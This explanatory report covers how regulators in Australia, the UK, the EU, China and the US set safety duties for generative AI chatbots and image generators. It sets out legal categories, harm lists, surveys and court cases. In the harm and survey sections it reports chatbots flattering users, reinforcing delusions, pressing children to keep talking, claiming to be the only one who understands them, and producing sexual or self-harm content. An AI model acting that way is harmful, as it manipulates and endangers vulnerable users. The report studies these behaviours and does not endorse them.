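# How regulators set safety expectations for generative AI products used by the public

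## What is being regulated, and the steps from a risk to a duty

A generative AI product is a service that lets a member of the public produce text, images, audio or video with a machine learning model. Such a model is a very large set of numbers that a company has adjusted by computer, using huge quantities of examples, until the model can produce new material resembling them. The most familiar product is ChatGPT, a chatbot from the US company OpenAI. Midjourney produces pictures, and *Generative AI*, a position statement from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also includes voice generators. These products are now in ordinary use. Eight in ten children in the UK use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

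Since 2023, governments and regulators have been deciding what companies must do to keep users of their generative AI products safe. A safety expectation is any statement by a public authority on that subject, whether it is advice a company may ignore or a duty a court will enforce.

### The model and the product

Most people use a product built around a model rather than the model itself, and the law often treats the two differently. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews how more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, along with the academic literature, distinguish models from systems, and then proposes its own definitions. A model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and its architecture (the design that fixes how those numbers combine). A system, EU law's word for roughly what the public would call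 the product, consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for entering inputs and receiving outputs. The European Commission also treats an interface as a component of the system.

In early 2023, the model inside ChatGPT was GPT-3.5. The product was the website where people typed, the accounts, the rules on who could sign up, and whatever filters OpenAI had placed around the model. OpenAI was both the developer (the company that trains a model) and the provider (the company that offers a product to the public).

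The company that develops a model and the company that builds a product on it are often different. AlienChat was a companion chatbot, designed to simulate a personal relationship with its user. China Daily reported that the Shanghai company behind it had connected the app to an overseas model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court found that the two people who developed and ran AlienChat had made money by producing obscene material, and it sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. As Sun and colleagues read the case, the court placed the fault with the makers of the app and not with the developer of the model, because components of the app had drawn out the obscene replies. Both people have appealed. By January 2026 the court had adjourned the hearing to wait for expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in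 landmark pornography case* (2026). The experts will presumably have to argue about, among other things, where to draw the line between model and product.

The line between an AI model and an AI system is harder to apply than it looks. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model, many of which define a model merely by its relation to a system. The EU's AI Act nonetheless gives separate duties to companies that supply models and companies that supply systems, though it confusingly calls both "providers". The distinction also matters for enforcement, because changing a system may not fix a problem in its model. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023 partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, and OpenAI got the product back into Italy by adding disclosures. As Sun and colleagues point out,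 the model may already have absorbed the data, in which case changing the website could not remove it.

### Why a chatbot is unlike a social network or a search engine

A social network carries what its users post, and a search engine links to pages that other people have published. In both cases a harmful item has an online address, and a regulator can order a company to deal with that item. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) can give a social network 24 hours to remove illegal material and, in certain conditions, a search engine 24 hours to stop linking to it, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025).

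A generative AI product makes the content itself when a user asks for it, and often nobody else sees it. Removing one reply does little, since the product can produce a similar one for the next person. Regulators therefore have to consider how the company designed the product. They also have trouble finding the harm, because a conversation with a chatbot is private and may go on for hours. The UK government acknowledges this difficulty in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

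A generative AI product may answer the same question differently each time. A chatbot's model calculates how probable each candidate for the next fragment of text is, and the product normally picks among the likely ones with some randomness. (Image generators usually start from random noise, with a similar result.) A screenshot of one bad reply therefore proves that the reply is possible but is weak evidence of how often it occurs. To measure frequency, the Shanghai court took a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 of AlienChat's paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of the chats, about 29%, as The Star reported. That figure covers only paying users, who were 24,000 of the 116,000 people registered, and the others may have had quite different conversations.

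### Who the regulators are

Several kinds of regulator can have authority over the same chatbot. Online safety regulators, such as eSafety, deal with harmful material and conduct on internet services. In the UK, Parliament gave this role to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which also oversees broadcasting, phones and post. Data protection regulators, such as Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), deal with how companies use information about people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, which would include a company's false claims about how safe its chatbot is. Medicines and devices regulators, such as the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, become involved when a company presents its chatbot as a way to diagnose or treat an illness, since the product may then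 count as a medical device. China's main authority, the Cyberspace Administration of China, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories because it covers online content, data and security together.

A regulator's title does not reliably show which harms it will deal with. The Garante acted against ChatGPT under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) sets out its four findings. The first two were ordinary privacy complaints, that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and that it had no proper legal basis for using the data in training. The third was that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. The fourth, which an online safety regulator could also have made, was that nothing kept out children under 13, whom OpenAI's own terms excluded and who could receive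 replies quite unsuitable for their age.

### From a promise to a statute

Safety expectations differ most in what happens to a company that ignores them. Voluntary commitments are the weakest kind. In 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Some of these commitments provided for outside oversight of how commercial AI systems work, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). A company that breaks such a commitment may be embarrassed, but the commitment itself gives no regulator the power to act.

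Guidance is advice from a public authority. For example, a company using eSafety's Safety by Design tools answers multiple-choice questions about its systems and gets a report on where it could improve. Using the tools and acting on the report are both voluntary. Some guidance carries more weight because it explains how an authority interprets a binding law. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do this, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists them with their dates.

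Australia also has an intermediate form, the published expectation. Its communications minister sets out what the government expects of online services in a formal instrument, the Basic Online Safety Expectations. The Australian Government's *Online Safety (Basic Online Safety Expectations) Amendment Determination 2024* (2024) added section 8A, on generative AI. Under this section, a provider is to take "reasonable steps" to build safety into generative AI features and to minimise, in advance, their use for unlawful or harmful purposes. Examples of these steps include assessing risks at every stage from design to after release, keeping unlawful or harmful material out of the training data as far as reasonably practicable, and detecting and stopping prompts that would generate such material.

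A company that does none of this breaks no enforceable rule. Reset.Tech Australia's *Statement on the Basic Online Safety Expectations Determination* objects that without enforcement such steps are "symbolic and effectively voluntary". This seems right about section 8A taken alone. But eSafety can send the company a transparency notice, a legal demand that it report how it protects users. A company that ignores the notice can face a penalty of up to 500 penalty units (A$165,000 at the rate of December 2025, and up to five times that for a corporation). eSafety may also use what it learns to open an investigation under binding rules.

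Those rules are codes and standards. In Australia, industry associations draft industry codes, and eSafety registers a code once it is satisfied that the code gives the community appropriate safeguards. eSafety writes industry standards itself, for instance after turning down an industry draft. Compliance with both is mandatory, but enforcement differs. eSafety can go straight to court over a breach of a standard. If a company breaches a code, eSafety may first direct it to comply, and can then go to court if the company disobeys. The maximum penalty for an individual is 30,000 penalty units, sixty times the maximum for ignoring a notice, and the maximum for a corporation is again five times as much.

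The terms "code" and "standard" mean different things in different places and fields. In the UK, Ofcom rather than industry drafts the codes under the Online Safety Act 2023, which then go to a minister. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) is a set of amendments that reached the Secretary of State on 16 November 2026. DLA Piper lists the EU's codes of practice on AI as voluntary. eSafety warns readers not to confuse its standards with the technical standards that engineers' bodies publish.

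A statute, which a legislature passes, has the greatest force, and most of the other kinds get theirs from one. Australia's expectations, codes and standards all rest on its Online Safety Act 2021. The EU wrote many duties directly into the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes as the first comprehensive AI law in the world. Older, more general statutes can also apply to AI products. The Shanghai court could convict AlienChat's makers without a special AI law because producing obscene material for profit was already a crime.

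In Australia, at least, the more enforceable rules cover a narrower range of harms. The expectation in section 8A covers anything unlawful or harmful, while the codes and standards cover listed classes of material, from child sexual abuse and terrorist material to pornography. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user to depend on it could plausibly fall under the expectation but outside the codes and standards, if its conversations never include the listed material.

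### From 2023 to 2026

The first prominent intervention, and one of the most drastic, came on 30 March 2023, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service there. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the conditions for lifting the order, including a clear notice to users, a way for people to have false statements about them corrected or erased, an immediate age gate based on the age a user typed in, and a proper age verification system by 30 September. OpenAI made changes, and DW reported that the service was back by the end of April. A fine came later. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued their Interim Measures for generative AI services, which are binding on products offered to the public in mainland China and took effect on 15 August. The White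 House announced its voluntary commitments on 21 July. Elsewhere, binding rules specifically on generative AI took longer. Australia had industry standards in 2024, and its industry associations drafted further codes in 2024 and 2025, whose coverage includes companion chatbots. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties in July 2026. In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The government opened a consultation on how to use that power on 8 December 2026, with regulations to follow in 2027.

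### Six steps from a risk to a duty

A regulator that wants to get from a worry about a product to a duty on a company has six things to do, whichever country it is in. They need not happen in order. The Garante stopped ChatGPT first, gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it was doing about the problems, and spelled out its detailed demands in between. The more usual sequence runs like this:

1. Name the harm. The UK government's proposals of December 2026 concern illegal content in particular, such as child sexual abuse material and content that encourages or assists suicide.
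2. Establish legal reach, which means finding a law that applies to this product and this company. In 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI. It decided against investigating xAI over the separate Grok app, as CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, recounts, because the Online Safety Act does not apply to every chatbot. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) describes the gap: the Act does not apply to a chatbot if people can interact only with it and with no other users, if it does not search several websites or databases, and if it cannot generate pornography.
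3. Gather information. On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent transparency notices to the providers of four companion chatbots, Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi. The eSafety Commissioner's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* concerns what the providers had done to protect children between July and September of that year.
4. Assess risk, by judging how likely the product is to cause the harm and how serious the harm would be. Australia and the UK both leave the first attempt to the provider, which knows its product best and also has an interest in a low score.
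5. Set duties and tests. A duty fixes what the provider must do, such as checking ages before it shows anyone sexual material. A test fixes how others can tell whether the provider has done enough, and China's technical standard goes as far as test questions with pass marks.
6. Check and enforce. Under the Online Safety Act Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has no such power over the chatbots that the Act does not yet cover.

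## Which harms regulators take these products to pose

Regulators name seven main groups of harm: child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images; encouragement of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating; sexual conversation with minors; emotional dependence and reinforced delusions; false or dangerous advice; fraud; and misuse of personal data. These harms have little in common beyond the product involved. Making child sexual abuse material is a serious crime in most countries, while a lonely person's growing attachment to a chatbot usually breaks no law and may sometimes do the person good.

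### Three routes to harm

The eSafety Commissioner sorts the risks of generative AI by how the harmful output comes about. A product may produce it without explicit prompting, as when a chatbot gives a wrong answer to a good-faith question about a medicine. A user may explicitly ask for it. Or the maker may have optimised the product to produce it, as with a pornography generator or a nudification tool, which makes a fake nude or sexual image from a picture of a real person.

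How a harm arises affects what a regulator can sensibly ask for. When harm arises without prompting, the user is normally the victim, and the provider has to find the fault by testing ordinary conversations. When a user asks for harmful material, the victim may be someone else, and the provider needs to recognise the request and refuse it. Neither remedy makes much sense for a nudification tool, because its only purpose is to make people appear nude in images. A regulator can only try to remove it from the market or, where the output is lawful for adults, keep children from using it.

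The boundaries are not sharp. eSafety notes that even general-purpose services that prohibit such material carry some risk, because people find ways around the safeguards. It also regards interactive products such as virtual girlfriend apps as more likely to be high-risk, since interactivity can increase the impact of material. Emotional dependence fits the scheme poorly, because users don't ask for it and a provider that has optimised its companion chatbot to be engaging may not see the result as harmful output.

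### How the products cause each harm

An image generator can produce images of child sexual abuse without having been trained on any, because a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography can combine the two when a user asks. For this reason eSafety thinks the most effective protection covers the training data, the users' prompts and the outputs together. It recommends matching tools, which compare files with known illegal material, and classifiers, which sort new material into categories. A nudification tool alters a photograph that the user supplies, typically replacing the clothes with an invented body. Because the face is real, classmates or colleagues will recognise the victim.

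A chatbot can encourage suicide or self-harm whether or not the user asks it to. Its model produces replies that fit the conversation so far, and after an hour of hopeless messages, another hopeless reply may fit better than one that changes the tone. Developers train their models to break this pattern and suggest help, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that such training can become less reliable in long conversations. A user may also ask outright for a method of self-harm or a starvation diet, sometimes saying it is research for a story.

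Sexual conversations between chatbots and minors often start because the product doesn't identify the user as a minor. If a provider relies on the age a user enters at sign-up, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 gets the version meant for adults. A companion chatbot may then play a romantic partner because its provider designed the character that way, and a general-purpose chatbot may do so because the user proposed a role-play.

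Emotional dependence develops over many conversations. Companion characters tend to be highly affirming and to form bonds that resemble human ones (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). They are also available at any hour. Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), the concern may lie in how an interaction develops. A child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends might come to rely on it without ever receiving a reply that a filter would block.

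Part of the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. Developers commonly train models to give replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. For most users the result is bad advice, for example about a quarrel. But if someone has begun to believe that his neighbours are spying on him, a chatbot that agrees and adds plausible detail can strengthen the delusion. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* proposes the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that arise through interaction with the chatbot. If people can become vulnerable in this way, a law that protects only groups already known to be vulnerable will miss some of the people harmed.

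A model can give false advice because it produces likely text, and a false sentence can be as likely and as fluent as a true one. The danger depends on what the reader does with the advice, so an invented drug dose might do far more harm than an invented film release date.

Generative AI lowers the cost and skill needed to commit fraud. Ofcom has written about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) that "demean, defraud and disinform". *Deepfakes*, a summary of that work by the law firm Wiggin, describes apps and websites that let people make them without technical skill. A fraudster can copy the voice of a victim's relative from a recording, or have a chatbot write a persuasive message in a language they barely know.

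Developers can misuse personal data by training a model on information about people who never agreed to it. This was one of the complaints about ChatGPT made by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Misuse can also occur when users confide in a chatbot because it appears to care. They may tell it secrets that few people would type into a search engine, and the company may store them.

### Four official lists

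Official lists of these harms differ because they serve different purposes. Australia's codes and standards list classes of material, including child abuse, terrorism, pornography, instructions for crime and drug use, and other content unsuitable for children. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance, issued its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which sets out 12 risks for organisations to manage voluntarily. China's technical standard on the security of generative AI services lists 31 risks in five groups.

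The fourth list comes from the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services that predates ChatGPT. The law places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million users in the EU, which must assess four categories of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on elections, public debate and public security; and effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's well-being. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT poses risks in all four categories comparable to those of very large platforms and search engines.

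| Harm | Australia's codes and standards | NIST profile | China's standard | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Listed | Listed | Covered as obscene content | Covered as illegal content |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Listed | Listed | Covered as harm to health | Covered under well-being |
| Emotional dependence | Not listed | Listed | No separate entry | Covered under well-being, if serious |
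| False information | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Covered where it affects elections or public health, for example |
| Misuse of personal data | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Covered as a fundamental right |
| Challenges to the political system | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

China's standard and the EU law differ most on politics. The first group of risks in China's standard, violations of "core socialist values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, so a Chinese provider has to put some political criticism in the same group as some material that is illegal almost everywhere. The EU law requires a service to assess its effect on elections and debate. Freedom of expression is one of the fundamental rights in the Act, so a service that suppressed lawful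 criticism could create a risk under EU law by doing something that Chinese rules demand.

NIST covers the widest range of subjects. Of the four, only NIST lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a separate risk, and only NIST includes the environmental impact of running the models. It is also alone in naming emotional entanglement with a chatbot, which it groups with over-reliance and the mistaken treatment of a machine as a person. China's standard differs from the others in covering trade secrets and unfair competition, and in calling for greater accuracy and reliability when a provider uses a model for purposes such as medical information or psychological counselling.

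Australia's list is the narrowest of the four. It omits dependence, although eSafety discusses it at length in its research and advice. The codes and standards rest on a classification system designed for films, publications and computer games, and a user's relationship with a product is hard to classify in this way.

### What surveys have found

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), from eSafety, is the most detailed official survey of harm. It questioned 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 online between 2 February and 4 March 2026, and found that 79% had used an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, or a companion chatbot. Only 8% had used a companion, which UTS estimates to be around 200,000 children nationally. But half of those who had used assistants had done so for personal or social reasons, such as getting advice on a situation in their lives or chatting about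 their feelings. A regulator that dealt only with companion apps would therefore miss most of the personal use.

One in five users (20%) reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. Herbert and colleagues put several quite different experiences under this heading:

- 13% reported controlling behaviour, which included a chatbot trying to keep them talking when they wanted to stop (8%) or suggesting that it was the only one that understood them (5%).
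- 9% said a chatbot had made mean, offensive or unfair remarks about a group of people.
- 6% had received harmful advice, for example that it was fine to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body.
- 6% had experienced bullying or hateful treatment themselves.
- 7% of the teenagers had received nude or sexual images or had chatted with the product about kissing or sex.

The 20% figure counts anything that had ever happened, however briefly. A child could plausibly have ticked the item about being kept talking because a chatbot ended its replies with another question. The researchers do not know whether the children had requested the sexual material. They recruited the children through parents on a commercial panel whose members had agreed to receive survey invitations. They weighted the results to match the population, but these families may still differ from others. The figure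 could also be too low, since a child may hide the use of a companion from a parent who arranged the survey.

Among teenagers who were gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse, 31% of users reported a potentially harmful interaction, against 16% of their straight peers. The first group had only 86 users, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Users in that group were also more likely to have told a chatbot secrets (29% against 10%). Of all the users, 32% had shared personal or sensitive information, not counting names and birthdays that a child might have entered to register, and 20% had shared photos of themselves or friends.

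Among the same children, 85% of users said a chatbot had made them feel something good at least some of the time, and 47% something bad. The most common bad feeling was confusion (36%), while 20% reported worry or anxiety and 15% hopelessness. The good feelings are not entirely a good sign, because the second most common, being "reassured or proved right" (62%), is one that a sycophantic chatbot would produce.

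Ofcom's research, published on 24 November 2026, covers use more than harm. In August and September, Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Among the children who had used a chatbot in the previous six months, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, according to Children of the Digital Age. A Bangla-language news report by bdnews24 (2026) adds that about 35% of child users used a chatbot daily, and that slightly more than a third of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had role-played with one. The same report states that, of 2,081 adults in Great Britain, 12% had talked with AI characters and 8% had used chatbots for mental health purposes.

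The 9% figure for wanting company may understate personal use, because a child asking for advice might not call it companionship. The UK charity Internet Matters (2025) found that 35% of child users said talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children, and that 12% talked to chatbots because they had no one else to speak with. A chatbot could comfort these children or substitute for finding better help, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two.

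The available survey evidence on false advice is weaker. Advanced Television's *Research: 5m+ Brits harmed by AI chatbot advice* (2026) reports that 23% of UK AI users surveyed by Uswitch, a price-comparison company, said incorrect chatbot advice had caused them a real problem. Embarrassment was the most common problem, and others included financial losses and health scares. The headline figure of more than five million people harmed uses a broad definition of harm and relies on respondents' own judgement of what caused it.

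### Counts and individual cases

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is about 1.2 million people a week.

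OpenAI's figures show how often people in distress talk to a chatbot, but not how many of them it made better or worse. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users even if it has no effect on anyone's mood. The company also designed the detection method and warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to measure, so small changes in the method could alter the figures considerably. The figures are still a strong reason to regulate what a chatbot does in these conversations, whether or not it caused the distress.

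Counts of AI-generated illegal images are a different kind of evidence, because no trial is needed to establish that a generative product made them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The count does not show which products people used or how much material the analysts never found.

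Most of the public evidence on chatbots' role in suicide and delusions comes from individual cases. Families have sued companies over deaths that followed long exchanges with chatbots, and transcripts from such cases can show exactly what a product wrote and prove that a safeguard failed. It is much harder to tell from one person's history what would have happened without the chatbot, particularly if the person was already ill. Cases that reach a court or a newspaper are also not a representative sample.

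### Does using a chatbot cause the harm?

The best evidence on loneliness and dependence comes from randomized experiments. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

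The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants largely chose how long to use it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used the chatbot more. It also cannot show how participants would have fared without a chatbot, because all of them had one.

De Freitas and colleagues reported more favourable results in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). In one experiment, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In another, week-long experiment, people felt less lonely after their sessions. The two papers are compatible, since a conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening even if months of such conversations displace friendships that would have relieved it for longer. Testing that would require an experiment lasting many months,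 with a comparison group that didn't use a companion chatbot.

The causal evidence on sycophancy is firmer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the chatbot more, which gives a provider a commercial reason to leave the fault in place. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do and did not follow the relationships afterwards.

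Chatbots can also change what people do. *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, published in October 2026, covers two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes on average. The researchers measured real decisions such as signing petitions, according to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026). Persuading someone to sign a petition is not a harm in itself, but the experiments show that researchers can measure behaviour as well as opinion.

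Researchers have also tested the products by posing as users. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held 180 test conversations with ten AI systems on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and rated the 1,800 replies. Children of the Digital Age reports that about one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots was high-risk, and that mainstream companions did worse than general-purpose assistants. The replies more often supported conspiracy theories than called for violence, and they tended to get worse as a conversation went on. Since these conversations had at most ten prompts, that trend gives some reason to worry about people who talk to chatbots for hours. The tests do not show that anyone came to believe the replies.

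These experiments on people included only adults. Regulators worry most about children, for whom causal evidence is scarcest, partly because no ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign a 12-year-old to a chatbot likely to cause harm.

### Whether regulators overstate the harms

Some official language goes further than the evidence. In comments published by eSafety, its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, described companion chatbots as "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds". But the agency's survey found that only 8% of children had ever used one and that good feelings were much more common than bad ones. A sceptic could add that parents and politicians have feared many new media, and that a rule based on fear might take away a useful source of support from people who have few others.

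These products also have benefits that should be counted. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study of young people in the UK, cites early research suggesting that companions can offer cheap, accessible emotional support. In the Uswitch survey, 21% of users said they opened up to friends and family more since turning to AI, while 16% said they did so less. Maples and colleagues reported in 2024 that 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. That finding is also self-reported and lacks a comparison group, so anyone who discounts surveys of harm for those reasons should discount it too.

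eSafety does not ignore benefits altogether. An information sheet for teachers from eSafety (2025) says that a companion may give neurodiverse young people a way to practise communication without fear of rejection. In eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, Inman Grant says that many children use AI tools in positive ways. The official lists of harms, however, give providers no credit for a lonely user who feels better, and an assessment made only from such a list will favour caution.

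Most of the safeguards regulators want would leave the benefits of chatbots largely intact. A chatbot can comfort someone and still give the number of a crisis line, and it can help a shy teenager practise conversation without sending sexual images. The case for waiting for more research also depends on the harm. Waiting would be absurd when a product generates child sexual abuse material, because the material has no benefit and there is no doubt about what the product made. Emotional dependence is much less certain, and regulators would need better evidence than they now have to limit how long or how warmly a chatbot may talk to an adult.

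## Which laws reach a chatbot or an image generator

Once a regulator has identified a harm, it needs a law that covers the product. Most online safety laws fit generative AI badly because lawmakers wrote them for posts that other people see, rather than content a product generates privately for one user.

Some governments found it easier than others to bring generative AI under their laws. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 has a broad residual category of internet services, which eSafety could apply to generative AI. China wrote its Interim Measures specifically for generative AI. The EU has put ChatGPT in an existing category, search engines, while the UK is writing a new category. US authorities rely on general consumer law and a growing number of state statutes.

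### The gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* defines a user-to-user service as one where what one person creates or uploads "may be encountered by another user, or other users, of the service". The Act covers ChatGPT because it can search the web. It also covers a site where users design characters and publish them for others. A companion app is neither a user-to-user service nor a search service if it talks only to its user and draws only on what its model learned in training.

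Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the duties on illegal content and children's safety apply to AI output only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or through search results. ChatGPT's summary of several web pages about extreme dieting could therefore fall under those duties, while advice it generates on the same subject without searching the web would not.

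Pornography has separate rules, which apply even if nobody shares or searches for anything. Ofcom was considering whether to use them against xAI over the standalone Grok app. The rules require only highly effective age checks, which keep children away from the images but don't protect a woman whose face appears in one. They also exclude text-only pornography, so they don't cover a chatbot whose erotic role-play is all text.

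The law lecturer Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts that the Act reaches as far as Ofcom has suggested. In November 2024 Ofcom wrote that anything produced by a chatbot that a user has made and shared is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson objects that a reply in a private chat is not something another user may encounter. The Act's definition of search results raises a similar problem. It covers content presented in response to a user's search request, but a chatbot often decides for itself whether to search. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, also treats the status of replies from a provider's own chatbot as an open question. A court might still agree with Ofcom.

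### The UK's plan to close it

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. This section lets the Secretary of State amend almost any part of that Act by regulations, with Parliament's approval, to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and of the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the serious crimes that the Online Safety Act singles out.

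An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that is. Read literally, the definition includes a bank's help-desk chatbot and an online word processor with a writing assistant. Ministers may therefore exempt some kinds of service and write different rules for others. For those that remain, they may:

- require providers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, as social networks and search engines must;
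- make providers report child sexual abuse material and deal with fraudulent advertisements;
- give Ofcom power to demand information, charge fees and impose fines;
- extend the rules to foreign services with sufficient links to the UK.

The consultation on using the power, which opened on 8 December 2026, covers how to close the gap, not whether to, and proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has included image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The government must give Parliament a progress report by 31 December 2026. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the gap will remain until regulations take effect.

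Rei-Anderson warned in February, before the new Act passed, that simply adding chatbots to the list of regulated services might achieve little. Existing duties require social networks to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, but that is not the main danger in a private chat. A separate category for chatbots could avoid this problem, since section 216A lets ministers write new duties as well as copy existing ones.

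Rei-Anderson also objects that chatbots can harm people with legal replies. This objection is harder to answer, because a power limited to illegal content and crime could not easily deal with an adult's emotional dependence on a chatbot. Ministers can, however, restrict children's access to particular services or features under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains.

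The new rules could also be too broad. Rei-Anderson asks how Hugging Face, a site where people download models, could assess every model it hosts. If providers had to monitor individual conversations for illegal content, users would lose privacy where many of them confide most.

Other UK laws already apply, or will apply, without section 216A. The Crime and Policing Act creates offences of making, possessing or supplying a tool that generates child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. Osborne Clarke notes that companies as well as individuals can commit these offences. Because the offences concern the tool itself, prosecutors need not show that anyone shared an image. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI in February 2026. Its powers depend on how a company uses personal data, and Grok had been altering pictures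 of real people.

### ChatGPT as a search engine in the EU

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Act's heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the additional duties, by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

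It was harder to decide whether a chatbot could be a search engine at all than to establish the user numbers, which were never in doubt. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives a later figure of 159.1 million.

Under Article 3(j), a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject, and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits this fairly well when it uses the web. A user types a question, and the product looks for relevant pages and writes an answer that may contain links. The answer's form should not matter, because the definition allows "any format". Some websites block OpenAI, but that should not matter either, as Lorente and Gardhouse point out, because Google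 doesn't index every page. They also cite recital 119 of the AI Act, part of that law's explanatory introduction, which describes a chatbot that searches websites as a possible form of search engine.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) made a similar case for designation in February but acknowledged that no court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI. It also warned that compliance costs might discourage new competitors, even though the heaviest duties fall only on very large services. Estimates of those costs for a single large platform ranged from $150 million to €260 million a year.

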